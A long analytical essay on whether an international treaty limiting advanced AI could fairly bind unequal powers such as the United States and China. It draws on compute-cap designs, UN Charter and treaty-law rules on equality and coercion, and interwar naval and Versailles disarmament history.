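# Whether an international AI treaty can treat unequal powers as equals

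## What equal terms, unequal power and humiliation mean in treaty-making

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international treaties that would limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. The drafts are chiefly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their rationale is that a state that held back alone would only give a rival the lead. To work, such a treaty would have to bind above all the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. The two are unequal, however, because American companies have access to far more of the best chips.

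That difference makes it hard to say what terms would be fair, because terms that reassure one side can repel the other. A weaker state may refuse a treaty that marks it as inferior, or sign under pressure and leave once it has grown stronger. A stronger state may refuse a treaty that gives up its lead, because it bargains with that lead and would rely on it if the treaty failed. Arms-control negotiators handled this difficulty in different ways during the twentieth century. A 1922 treaty set a 5:5:3 ratio for American, British and Japanese battleships. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and required the other parties to forgo them.

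Most AI treaty proposals regulate compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can trace software. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). They measure a stock of mixed hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that rate for 100 days deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation in one training run or the capacity that one party holds. A permitted use is an activity that a treaty allows on monitored chips, such as running an existing medical model.

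### The same rule for unequal states

Suppose State A holds 10 million H100-equivalents, State B holds 2 million, and they agree that no party may hold more than 2 million. This treaty has formal symmetry, meaning its text gives every party the same rights and duties, whatever its strength. But A must shut down 8 million units and B none. If the treaty instead barred every party from adding to the chips it already has, it would still be formally symmetric, but A would keep its five-to-one lead and B would give up the chance to catch up for as long as the treaty lasted.

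Neither version has symmetry of effect, which would require the treaty to burden and benefit the parties about equally in practice. A proportional cut seems to come closer. If each state gives up half, A falls to 5 million and B to 1 million, so each loses the same share. But B could object that its remaining million is no longer enough for its hospitals and factories while A still has plenty to spare, and A could object that it has destroyed five times as much hardware. Anyone can check formal symmetry by reading the treaty, but symmetry of effect depends on what is measured (chips, money, security, future growth), and each government has reason to prefer the measure that favors its own case.

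Treaty drafters have a small stock of designs for this situation, and the table applies each of them to the same two states.

| Design | Rule | Example with A at 10 million and B at 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same ban | No party may carry out a given activity | Neither may train a superintelligence; A gives up a race it was winning |
| Equal ceiling | The same numerical limit for each party | At 2 million, A cuts 8 million and B cuts nothing |
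| Fixed ratio | Limits in a stated proportion | At 5:3, A comes down to 5 million and B may rise to 3 million |
| Two-class treaty | One named group of states has rights that the rest lack | A may train large models under supervision; B may not |
| Different schedules | One final rule, with different dates | Both come down to 1 million, A within two years and B within six |
| Weighted votes | Votes in the governing body vary with size or contribution | If votes follow chips, A casts ten and B two |

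The fixed ratio in the table is generous to B in material terms. B may expand by half while A loses half, which narrows the gap between them from 5:1 to 5:3. Yet the treaty publicly assigns B a lower rank. An equal ceiling of 10 million would not, even though B might lack the money or factories to reach it. Some governments care a great deal about that distinction. They claim equality of rights, meaning that a state may in principle do whatever the other parties may do, whether or not it ever does. Such a government might accept fewer chips in practice and still reject a clause that forbade it to have more.

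Weighted votes differ from the other designs because they determine who makes later decisions without changing the current limits. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, ties voting power largely to each member's financial quota. A treaty also needs a rule for inspections. Under reciprocal inspection, each party admits inspectors on the same terms as it sends them, so A could examine B's data centres only if B could examine A's. A single treaty can combine several of these arrangements. For example, it could apply the same ban on dangerous training to every party, set different schedules for scrapping chips, and use weighted votes in the body that amends the ban and the schedules.

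### Sovereign equality and the veto

International law starts from the premise that states are equal. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", and Article 18 gives each member one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. *A political theory of state equality* grounds this equality in respect for political communities, which it says need not be democratically legitimate or particularly just.

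The Charter also contains a large exception. Article 23 names five permanent members of the fifteen-seat Security Council: China, France, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote, as in the Assembly, but under Article 27(3) a decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes, including the concurring votes of the permanent members. One permanent member can therefore block such a decision alone, while it would take seven elected members to do the same. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

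The UN Charter divides arms control between the General Assembly, where all members have an equal vote, and the Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. Article 11 lets the Assembly consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations about them. Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a system to regulate armaments, and under Article 25 every member agrees to carry out the Council's decisions.

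In *Great powers and outlaw states*, the legal scholar Gerry Simpson (2004) described how a legal order built on sovereign equality has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century. He called this arrangement "legalised hegemony". Under his definition, which Simpson (2012) repeats in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, minor powers recognise the superior status of a powerful elite of states "as a political fact", and that recognition gives rise to constitutional privileges, rights and duties. The members of the elite deal with one another on a rough footing of sovereign equality.

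Simpson's definition requires smaller states to recognise the hierarchy, but only as a fact of politics, and they may resent it. The German jurist Heinrich Triepel, whom Simpson quotes in a note, thought hegemony required oppression to have turned into "a feeling of joyful subordination". Under Simpson's definition, an AI treaty faces two separate problems of equality. The United States and China would each expect the other to treat it as a member of the elite, and some 190 other states would have to decide whether to accept privileges for those two. China has experience of both positions, since it has a veto in the UN Security Council and its political memory is of other countries imposing terms on it.

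### Unequal treaties and coerced consent

Historians use the term "unequal treaties" for agreements that Britain, France, Russia, the United States and other powers made with China, Japan and Korea in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, required China to cede Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay an indemnity. Later agreements added extraterritoriality, the right of foreigners to live under their own country's law. A British merchant accused of a crime in Shanghai went before a British consul, but Chinese merchants in London had no equivalent right. Japan accepted similar terms from the United States in 1858. Britain, Russia, the Netherlands and France obtained them within the year, helped by a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives one country whatever terms another has obtained. Japan itself imposed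 unequal treaties from the late 1870s.

Official Chinese history places these agreements in the "century of humiliation", from the First Opium War to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. The Chinese government has deliberately kept the memory alive, including through a Patriotic Education Campaign, begun in the early 1990s, that used schools and the news media to teach that foreign powers had humiliated a great civilisation. The French political scientist Bertrand Badie, whose work LSE's *Book Review* (2017) discusses, sees China's treatment after the Opium Wars as one example of how dominant states have systematically humiliated others and given the humiliation legal form. If an AI treaty gave foreign inspectors powers in Chinese data centres but gave Chinese inspectors none in American ones, Chinese critics could readily compare the arrangement to the consular courts.

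The phrase "unequal treaty" covers two complaints. One is that the main duties fell on one side. The other is that the weaker side did not consent freely, as when Chinese officials signed the Treaty of Nanjing with British warships on the river. Modern treaty law provides a remedy for the lack of free consent but not for unequal terms.

Before the First World War, lawyers generally considered a peace treaty valid even if the victor had imposed it by force. States moved away from that doctrine after renouncing war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, and they codified the new rule in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if another state obtained it by coercing its representative through acts or threats against that person. Article 52 covers coercion of the state itself, voiding any treaty procured by "the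 threat or use of force" in violation of the principles of the UN Charter.

Coercion is a powerful plea. It invalidates the whole treaty, not just the offending clauses, and a state can still raise it after years of compliance, whereas it can lose the right to plead fraud or error that way. But the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them, so it does not cover the 1842 Treaty of Nanjing. Article 75 also allows for obligations that fall on an aggressor as a consequence of measures under the UN Charter.

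Some governments had hoped Article 52 would void more treaties than it does. Mongolia welcomed the draft of what became Article 52, together with the draft article after it, as declaring unequal treaties null and void, in comments reprinted by AALCO, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization. AALCO also published a report by a sub-committee of its predecessor, in which the majority wanted to add the words "or by economic or political pressure" to the draft and the Japanese member wanted to leave it unchanged. The final article mentions only force. The conference put the wider principle into a separate declaration, which appears in its Final Act (United Nations, 1969). The declaration "solemnly condemns" military, political or economic pressure to make a state conclude a treaty, but it is not one of the Convention's articles and makes no treaty void. A year later, the preamble of the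 United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion against a state's political independence.

This gap could matter a lot for AI, where the obvious way to pressure a state is to restrict its supply of chips. Suppose State A cut off State B's chip imports until B signed a treaty. On the usual reading, "force" in Article 52 means armed force, so B could not use the article to invalidate the treaty, though its grievance would carry real political weight.

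### Humiliation, loss and complaint

Humiliation is hard to study as a grievance unless the term has a fairly narrow meaning. In *The Consequences of Humiliation*, the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart (2020) examined how humiliating events shape foreign policy. *Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022) quotes her definition of humiliation as an emotional response to the "perceived undeserved decline of one's status in the eyes of others". The word "undeserved" separates humiliation from shame, in which a person or state accepts responsibility for the decline. Humiliation also differs from plain anger because it brings self-doubt and a sense of powerlessness.

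For treaty-making, a useful definition of perceived humiliation is a government's or public's belief that the terms publicly mark their state as inferior. This is narrower than Barnhart's definition, which also covers lost battles. Rathbun and colleagues report that Barnhart counts the denial of rights that a state expects for its rank as humiliating, and regards post-war treaties that impose lasting restrictions and inferior status as particularly demoralising. The reaction depends on the gap between how a state sees itself and how others treat it, so an aspiring great power is more likely to feel humiliated than a small country. A state can feel humiliated even if nobody intended an insult, and it may have an inflated idea of its position. In his introduction to the roundtable, Brian Rathbun notes that the reviewers doubt whether anyone can predict which outcomes will humiliate whom.

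Material loss is different from humiliation. Under an equal ceiling of 2 million chips, State A loses four-fifths of its stock, and its leaders may hate the bargain, but nothing in it ranks A below B. If the treaty instead left both stocks untouched and listed only B as a state that requires supervision, B would lose no chips, but its leaders could still feel humiliated. Under the Treaty of Nanjing, China lost territory and money and also had to accept a lower standing.

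A government may also complain of humiliation for tactical reasons, to extract a better offer or gather support at home. Barnhart studied the domestic incentives that lead politicians to evoke national humiliation. Because of these incentives, a speech about dignity is weak evidence by itself that the grievance is sincere. The evidence is stronger when a government turns down a materially better offer because the wording gives it a lower status, or when its private papers match its public protests. A government that drops its complaint in return for another 200,000 chips was probably bargaining. But a government can have both motives, and a leader who stirs up resentment to gain leverage in the talks may find that the public will no longer let him sign.

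## 1919–1936: naval ratios for Japan and disarmament for Germany

Between the two world wars, Japan and Germany had lower arms limits than their main rivals, and both abandoned those limits in the 1930s. Japan negotiated a fixed ratio for its battleships in 1921–22 and could have refused it. The Allies dictated Germany's disarmament in the Treaty of Versailles of 1919, after defeating it in the First World War, and threatened to resume the war if it did not sign. Both governments later complained of humiliation and demanded equality. Hardliners in both countries exploited real insults, but the timing of the two exits has more to do with who had gained power at home. Critics of unequal treaties, including some who now write about AI, are therefore only partly right to cite these cases as proof that such terms insult the weaker party until it leaves.

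### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the war the United States, Britain and Japan all had plans for new battleships that they could hardly afford. Japan's "eight-eight" programme alone called for eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building and scrap much of what they had, and he listed the ships by name. The delegates signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), better known as the Washington Naval Treaty, set these totals for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers:

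| Party | Capital ships, tons | Share of US total | Aircraft carriers, tons | Share of US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 | 44% |

Each navy began with a named list of ships it could keep, and it would reach its capital-ship total as those ships aged and were replaced. Alongside the ratio, the treaty set limits that were the same for every party. None could build a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons or arm one with guns larger than 16 inches, and no other warship except a carrier could exceed 10,000 tons. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Although it provided for no inspectors, battleships took years to build in yards that foreign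 attachés could watch, so a whole extra ship would have been hard to hide.

A concession to one party can upset a fixed ratio, so that the others need concessions too. This happened with the new Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had put on his list for scrapping and Japan insisted on keeping. According to the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018), Japan kept *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, the Americans completed two battleships that were nearly finished, and Britain won permission to build two new ones.

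France complained instead that the treaty made it Italy's equal. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) observed that the Iberian peninsula divides France's two coasts far more than the Italian peninsula divides Italy's. France would have to split its ships between the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, so equal tonnage gave Italy the advantage.

### Japan's demand for 70 per cent

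In June 1921, before the conference, the Japanese navy's committee on arms limitation resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 per cent of American naval strength. Inhwan Oh's *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (2025) traces the figure to the planners' rule of thumb that an attacking fleet needs to be at least 50 per cent larger than the defending one. If Japan had 70 per cent of American tonnage, the American fleet would be about 1.43 times as large as the Japanese, too small by this rule to attack with a reasonable hope of winning. If Japan had 60 per cent, the American fleet would be about 1.67 times as large, which would be enough.

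The difference between 60 and 70 per cent came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the board of senior officers that advised the American navy secretary wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's. A ratio of 60 per cent was halfway between the 50 per cent the American navy wanted for Japan and the 70 per cent the Japanese navy wanted.

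Two Japanese admirals disagreed about whether to accept the American proposal. Vice Admiral Kato Kanji called it "outrageous" and held that 70 per cent was already Japan's maximum concession. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the delegation, thought this position "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but he gave more weight to Japan's international position and to cooperation with the United States and Britain. According to Oh, he also pointed out in December 1921 that Japan was struggling to pay for its own programme, could not match a further American expansion, and could borrow only from the Americans. He had enough prestige to overrule Kato Kanji and did so.

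In return, Japan obtained Article XIX of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament*, in which the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories and to leave existing repair facilities as they were. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110° longitude, which left Britain free to fortify Singapore. For Japan, it covered Formosa (now Taiwan), the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other groups, but not the main Japanese islands.

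All three powers took on the same duty, but it affected them differently. A battle fleet of the 1920s needed fuel, docks and repairs close to where it fought. Without a strong base in Guam or the Philippines, the American fleet would have had to operate from Hawaii, some 6,000 kilometres from Japan, while the Japanese fleet fought near home. The American navy also had an Atlantic coast to guard. Japan thus had a good claim to local superiority with 60 per cent of the American tonnage. The treaty offset Japan's lower ratio with this geographic advantage, but Japanese politicians would later find the ratio much easier to explain to voters than the advantage.

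The bargaining was also unequal because the Americans were reading Japan's cables. According to the US Army, Herbert Yardley's code-breaking bureau, funded jointly by the State Department and the army, deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. American Heritage, a history magazine, reports that the Americans could wait because they knew Tokyo was pressing for 10 to 7 but had already decided to settle for 10 to 6 if it had to. The NSA, today's American signals-intelligence agency, more cautiously judges the decrypts "of mixed importance". The intercepts help explain why Hughes held firm, but not why Tokyo was willing to accept 60 per cent. Yardley revealed the operation in a book in 1931, just as Japanese opinion was turning against the naval treaties.

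### The London treaty and the common upper limit

The argument between the two Katos became a split within the Japanese navy. The "treaty faction", based in the Navy Ministry, wanted to keep the limits. The "fleet faction", based in the Naval General Staff and led by Kato Kanji, wanted to end them. Sadao Asada's *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (1993) uses previously unstudied Japanese naval records to trace the contest between the two offices up to its climax in the early 1930s. In a review of a later book by Asada, The Japan Society dates the General Staff's open struggle with the ministry from Kato Tomosaburo's death in 1923 and adds that the failure to win a 70 per cent ratio had alienated a large section of naval opinion.

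That section was not yet in charge. In 1927 the powers met in Geneva to extend the limits to smaller warships, and Japan's delegates treated 70 per cent as a guide for negotiation. The talks failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree with each other. According to Oh, a navy research committee reported in 1928 that most of the service thought the Washington system had benefited Japan.

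The powers tried again in London in 1930 and succeeded. Under Article 1 of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they agreed to put off building replacement battleships through 1936. Britain, the United States and Japan also set totals for the other classes. Japan received about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, at 52,700 tons each. Its total across these classes was 367,050 tons, or 69.75 per cent of the Americans' 526,200. The United States also agreed to build its heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan's actual tonnage in that class would stay near 70 per cent of the American figure until the next conference. Senator David Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador to Britain, had worked out the compromise.

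In eight years Japan had moved from 60 per cent in battleships to almost all of its original demand in everything else. Oh describes a crowd at Tokyo Station on 19 June 1930 shouting "Banzai" to welcome the negotiators home, while newspapers dismissed the navy's objections as special pleading. Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, resigned in protest. His supporters accused the government of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces by overriding the staff. In November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year.

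The Depression then ruined Japanese farmers and discredited the parties and financiers who had linked naval restraint with balanced budgets and the gold standard. In September 1931 the army seized Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. In 1932 extremists murdered the former finance minister Inoue Junnosuke, and young naval officers and army cadets killed the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, on 15 May. Their light sentences showed how much sympathy they had. Over the next two years the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced the senior moderates out of the navy. In 1933 he told an American news agency that Japan would demand new ratios at the next conference.

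By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", an equal ceiling for Japan, Britain and the United States. American negotiators replied that equal fleets would give unequal security, because the United States had two oceans to defend and Japan had only its own part of one. Each side had a respectable idea of equality, Japan's based on equal limits and the Americans' on equal security, which they said the ratio already provided.

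An obvious compromise was to recognise Japan's right to parity in return for a promise not to build up to it. In October 1934 Matsudaira, who had negotiated the unequal ratios of 1930, ruled this out. Oh quotes him as saying that any agreement to stay below the common maximum would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system". On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936, after the others had refused the common limit. The *Washington Post* saw "no cause for excitement". According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders also took the news calmly, because they were sure they could win an arms race.

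### Why Japan left

In November 1934 the American delegate Norman Davis suggested to Matsudaira that Japan was hostile to the naval ratio because its public had misunderstood it. As Oh recounts, Matsudaira answered that the real cause was the American Immigration Act of 1924. He said the Japanese took the Act as a deliberate attempt to brand them an inferior race and saw the same judgement in the ratio. President Franklin Roosevelt read a report of the exchange and called the complaint "nothing more or less than a smoke screen".

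The political scientist Steven Ward (2017), in *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers*, takes such complaints much more seriously than Roosevelt did. His central idea is "status immobility", the belief that a state can never reach the rank it deserves because the existing order prevents it. Race was the clearest such obstacle for Japan, which could win wars and build factories but could not change the race of its people. In Ward's theory, this belief makes some leaders want to lash out at the order and its defenders. It also helps hardliners at home, because moderates struggle to justify membership of institutions that appear to deny their country respect.

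Japan had good reason to hold this belief. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, it proposed that the Covenant of the League of Nations endorse racial equality. Australia and the United States suspected that the clause was meant to open their countries to Japanese immigrants, and Britain also opposed it, partly under Australian pressure. President Woodrow Wilson defeated the clause by ruling that it needed a unanimous vote. The Japanese delegate Makino Nobuaki warned the conference of the consequences, calling pride "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

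The 1924 Act was more purely an insult. Since 1908 Japan had itself limited emigration to the United States under an informal bargain, and in return the Americans had not excluded Japanese people by law. Congress now did so, on the ground that they were ineligible for citizenship. Under the quota formula used for European countries, fewer than 200 people a year could have come from Japan. Exclusion therefore made very little difference to the number of arrivals, but it made the United States' ranking of the Japanese much more public.

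But as Oh stresses, the dates do not fit a simple theory that humiliation drove Japan out of the naval treaties. Japan signed the Washington treaty after the insult of 1919. After the insult of the 1924 Immigration Act, Shidehara Kijuro, foreign minister from June of that year, thought further protest useless and let the matter drop, and public anger faded. Japan went on to send willing delegates to Geneva and sign at London. It left the treaty system only in the mid-1930s, when its ratio was better than it had ever been.

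Oh argues that the desire for status kept Japan inside the system for most of this time. The governing elite wanted to stand with the Western powers and apart from the rest of Asia, and they accepted fewer ships in exchange for membership of a three-power naval club that showed this standing. The Washington delegates' reports give this reading some support. They praised "American efforts not to hurt our feelings or honor" and found Hughes surprisingly considerate. Because he treated Japan as a great power, the unequal terms he proposed were easier to accept.

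Oh's account also has a weakness, because it relies on a consensus among Japan's leaders that held until the Depression, and that consensus was much weaker in the navy than in the cabinet. By February 1923 the official defence policy had already dropped Kato Tomosaburo's principle of avoiding war with the United States, and it cited racial prejudice in California as one reason to expect conflict. An insult may also take time to have its effect. The Depression explains why voters and officers wanted a new policy, but not, by itself, why so many of them were ready to see a ratio in a naval treaty as a mark of inferiority. Kato Kanji had been telling them for a decade that it was one, and the events of 1924 had made his claim easier to believe.

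Ward's claim is also narrower than critics sometimes suppose. In a round table on his book (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues 2019, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*), Kanti Bajpai objected that security and economic interests could explain much of the same behaviour, and that Ward himself concedes them a role by the end of each case. Ward replied that he meant to explain sharp turns against the international order by status, rather than most of Japanese policy. One such turn was Japan's withdrawal from the League in 1933, after the League had rejected its case on Manchuria. The evidence is disputed even for the withdrawal. According to Oh, Japanese leaders decided to leave only when the army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933, which they expected to bring sanctions and probable expulsion.

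Strategy explains the navy's opposition to the ratios better than the public's. Kato Kanji's demand for 70 per cent came from a calculation about battle, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria had made war with the United States more likely. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, the Naval General Staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which led to the *Yamato* class, at well over 60,000 tons each. The staff hoped to overcome American numbers with ships more powerful than any that could fit through the Panama Canal. The Washington treaty forbade such ships to everyone, so even an equal ceiling on total tonnage would not have satisfied the planners unless the limits on individual ships were also lifted. This is probably the best evidence that a wish for weapons as well as respect lay behind Matsudaira's talk of disguised inferiority.

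Leaving the treaty was, however, a poor strategy for Japan. According to the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, Japan entered the talks with 55 per cent of American capital-ship strength but only 18 per cent of American GDP. If both countries had spent the same share of income on battleships, Japan would in time have had 18 tons for every 100 American tons, whereas the treaty allowed it 60. Kato Tomosaburo understood, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* notes, that by accepting limits on its own fleet Japan got the Americans to reduce theirs. The treaty also relieved the Japanese budget, in which armaments fell from 47.8 per cent of spending in 1920 to 28.4 per cent in 1930.

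The United States had the factories for a larger navy, but Congress was reluctant to pay for the big programme it had approved in 1916, and through the 1920s it let the navy fall well below what the treaties allowed. Without a treaty, a determined Japan might therefore have done better than 60 per cent of American tonnage for some years. But that advantage would have lasted only until the United States felt threatened. In July 1940 Congress authorised about 1.3 million tons of new warships in a single act, more than four times the battleship tonnage that Japan had found too small. Japan's departure from the treaties also ended the freeze on American bases in the western Pacific.

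By 1934, Japan's leaders were no longer free to say in public that the ratio was a good bargain. *Return to great power competition*, a chapter on the navy's publicity, describes how journalists with naval connections argued the two factions' cases through the 1920s. It also describes how the navy lost control of the debate after the London treaty and the seizure of Manchuria, then tried from mid-1933 to regain it by speaking in its own name. The navy had therefore caused some of the public anger that made compromise impossible, and the memory of Inukai's murder discouraged civilians from contradicting it.

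Cheating explains less of the naval treaties' collapse. Carriers of under 10,000 tons did not count towards the Washington totals, so Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay below that limit, and the 1930 treaty ended the exemption. Several Japanese cruisers also exceeded their permitted or declared tonnage. These breaches gave Japan a modest advantage, but neither the Americans nor the British left because of them. If Japan could cheat without penalty, it had a reason to stay in a treaty that still bound its rivals.

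In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, the think-tank analyst Matthew Costlow (2022) concludes more generally from the Washington conference that arms control ratifies political decisions governments have already made. The treaty worked in 1922 because leaders in Washington, London and Tokyo all wanted to spend less on ships. By 1934 Japan's leaders wanted to spend more. Humiliation played some part in bringing them to power and a larger part in their rhetoric afterwards. It is hard to show that humiliation would have broken the treaties without the Depression, the invasion of Manchuria and the political assassinations in Japan.

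### Versailles and the German claim to equal rights

Germany's limits were far harsher than Japan's. Part V of the Treaty of Versailles cut the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers, abolished conscription and the general staff, and banned tanks, military aircraft, poison gas and submarines. The navy could keep six old battleships and replace them only with ships of up to 10,000 tons. Inter-Allied commissions inspected German barracks and factories, but Germany had no right to inspect those of other countries. The western Rhineland had to stay free of German troops.

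The opening words of Part V of the Treaty of Versailles gave German disarmament a purpose beyond punishment, which was to make possible "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". In their reply to German protests in June 1919, the Allies likewise described it as a first step towards a general reduction. Lawyers disagreed about whether these statements bound the victors, but the statements were politically useful to every German government. Ten years later, France still had a large conscript army and an air force, and Germans of almost all parties could argue that they had kept their side of a bargain and the Allies had not.

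Germany had not fully complied with the disarmament terms. In the 1920s its army trained pilots at Lipetsk and tank crews near Kazan, both in the Soviet Union, and its navy preserved its knowledge of submarines through a design office in the Netherlands. The last Allied inspectors left in early 1927 with many violations on record. Still, the secret programmes were small. Germany had no serious air force or tank force when Hitler took office in 1933, so the limits had kept its armaments down even as resentment of them grew.

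The German slogan was *Gleichberechtigung*, or equality of rights. It left open whether the other powers would disarm to Germany's level or Germany would rearm to theirs, so a moderate could support the claim without saying which he expected. When the World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, the German delegates asked for formal equality, with the same treaty binding everyone and replacing Part V. France replied that equal rights would immediately make Germany the stronger power, because it had more people and more industry, and that France would need guarantees of its security first. That summer Germany announced that it would stay away from the conference until the other powers accepted its claim to equality.

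Ward treats Germany's turn from caution in the late 1920s and early 1930s as another case of blocked status. In one respect, Germany fits his mechanism better than Japan does, because its inferiority was written into the treaty article by article. But material aims are just as visible in the German case. In November 1932, while German diplomats were asking for equality in principle, the army approved a plan to expand well beyond 100,000 men.

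### What late equality bought

On 11 December 1932 Britain, France, Italy, the United States and Germany issued the Five-Power Declaration. It said that the disarmament conference should be guided by the principle of granting Germany, and the other states disarmed by the peace treaties, "equality of rights in a system which would provide security for all nations". This wording combined Germany's demand for equality with France's condition of security, but settled neither. The declaration specified no troop numbers, weapons or dates, and nobody had designed the security system on which equality depended.

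The declaration achieved its immediate object, as Germany went back to Geneva. It also permanently changed the argument, since the former Allies could no longer maintain that Germany's inferior status was right in itself and could only dispute how fast it should end. But it did not strengthen the German government that had won it. The chancellor, Kurt von Schleicher, fell within seven weeks, for reasons that had little to do with Geneva, and Hitler succeeded him on 30 January 1933. Hitler, who had built a movement on the injustice of Germany's unequal status, thus inherited the concession that moderates had sought for years.

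Hitler told his generals on 3 February 1933 that rebuilding the armed forces came first. But he kept Germany in the disarmament conference for some months, while it was too weak to risk a break. In March the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed limits including 200,000 soldiers each for Germany, Italy and Poland, and the same for France at home. This would have let Germany double its army legally. By October, alarmed by the new regime, Britain and France wanted to spread the change over about eight years and to supervise Germany for the first four before the other powers disarmed. On 14 October Germany left both the conference and the League, and Hitler told the public that Germany's honour had left it no choice. A month later some 95 per cent of voters approved in a plebiscite run by the dictatorship.

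Hitler had given his generals their instructions eight months before the October plan, and no ceiling that France could have accepted would have allowed the army he wanted. The plan therefore probably did not drive Germany out, though it arguably humiliated Germany a second time by taking back what the declaration had granted, and it certainly made it easier for Hitler to leave with the country behind him. Nobody can say with confidence whether the same concession in 1927 or 1930 would have saved the moderates. They would have had time to show voters a result, but they would still have had to face the Depression.

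Germany openly repudiated Part V of the Treaty of Versailles by announcing conscription in March 1935. Three months later Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement without consulting France. It let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage, or roughly 420,000 tons. Hitler was delighted, although the ratio was much lower than the 60 per cent that Japan had just rejected as an insult. He was pleased because he had suggested the figure himself, the agreement released Germany from the Versailles naval limits, and a great power had negotiated with him as one government with another.

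The agreement gave Germany the right to as many submarines as Britain, and Germany promised to stay at 45 per cent unless it judged that circumstances required more. Matsudaira had refused the same device, a right coupled with a promise not to use it, and Tokyo found it intolerable in 1934. Berlin accepted it in 1935, so the form of the clause cannot have decided the matter. Germany also conceded little. Its shipyards would need years to reach 35 per cent, so the limit barely constrained what it could do, and the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany declared at 35,000 tons, came out at more than 41,000. In December 1938 Germany claimed its parity in submarines. Hitler renounced the whole agreement on 28 April 1939, when his fleet was still well short of the tonnage it allowed him.

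## 1946–2026: nuclear treaties with two classes of state

The interwar treaties ranked existing fleets and armies. In 1945 the gap between states became more extreme, because only the United States had the atomic bomb. The next year American officials proposed a plan under which no country would eventually own a bomb or a plant able to make one. The Soviet Union rejected it, largely over the terms that would apply until then. In 1968 the same two governments sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides its parties into five states with nuclear weapons and everybody else. Almost every country has joined this openly unequal treaty, while the plan that promised equality never came into force. This record is evidence against the view that unequal terms by themselves drive states away.

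### International ownership of dangerous plants

In early 1946 Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. Its consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped it most.

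The consultants wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to run all dangerous nuclear activities itself, because they did not believe that inspection alone could work. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors in a nationally owned plant would have to detect the misuse of lawful equipment. Under the Authority, a national uranium mine would be illegal whatever the miners intended, and inspectors would only have to find it.

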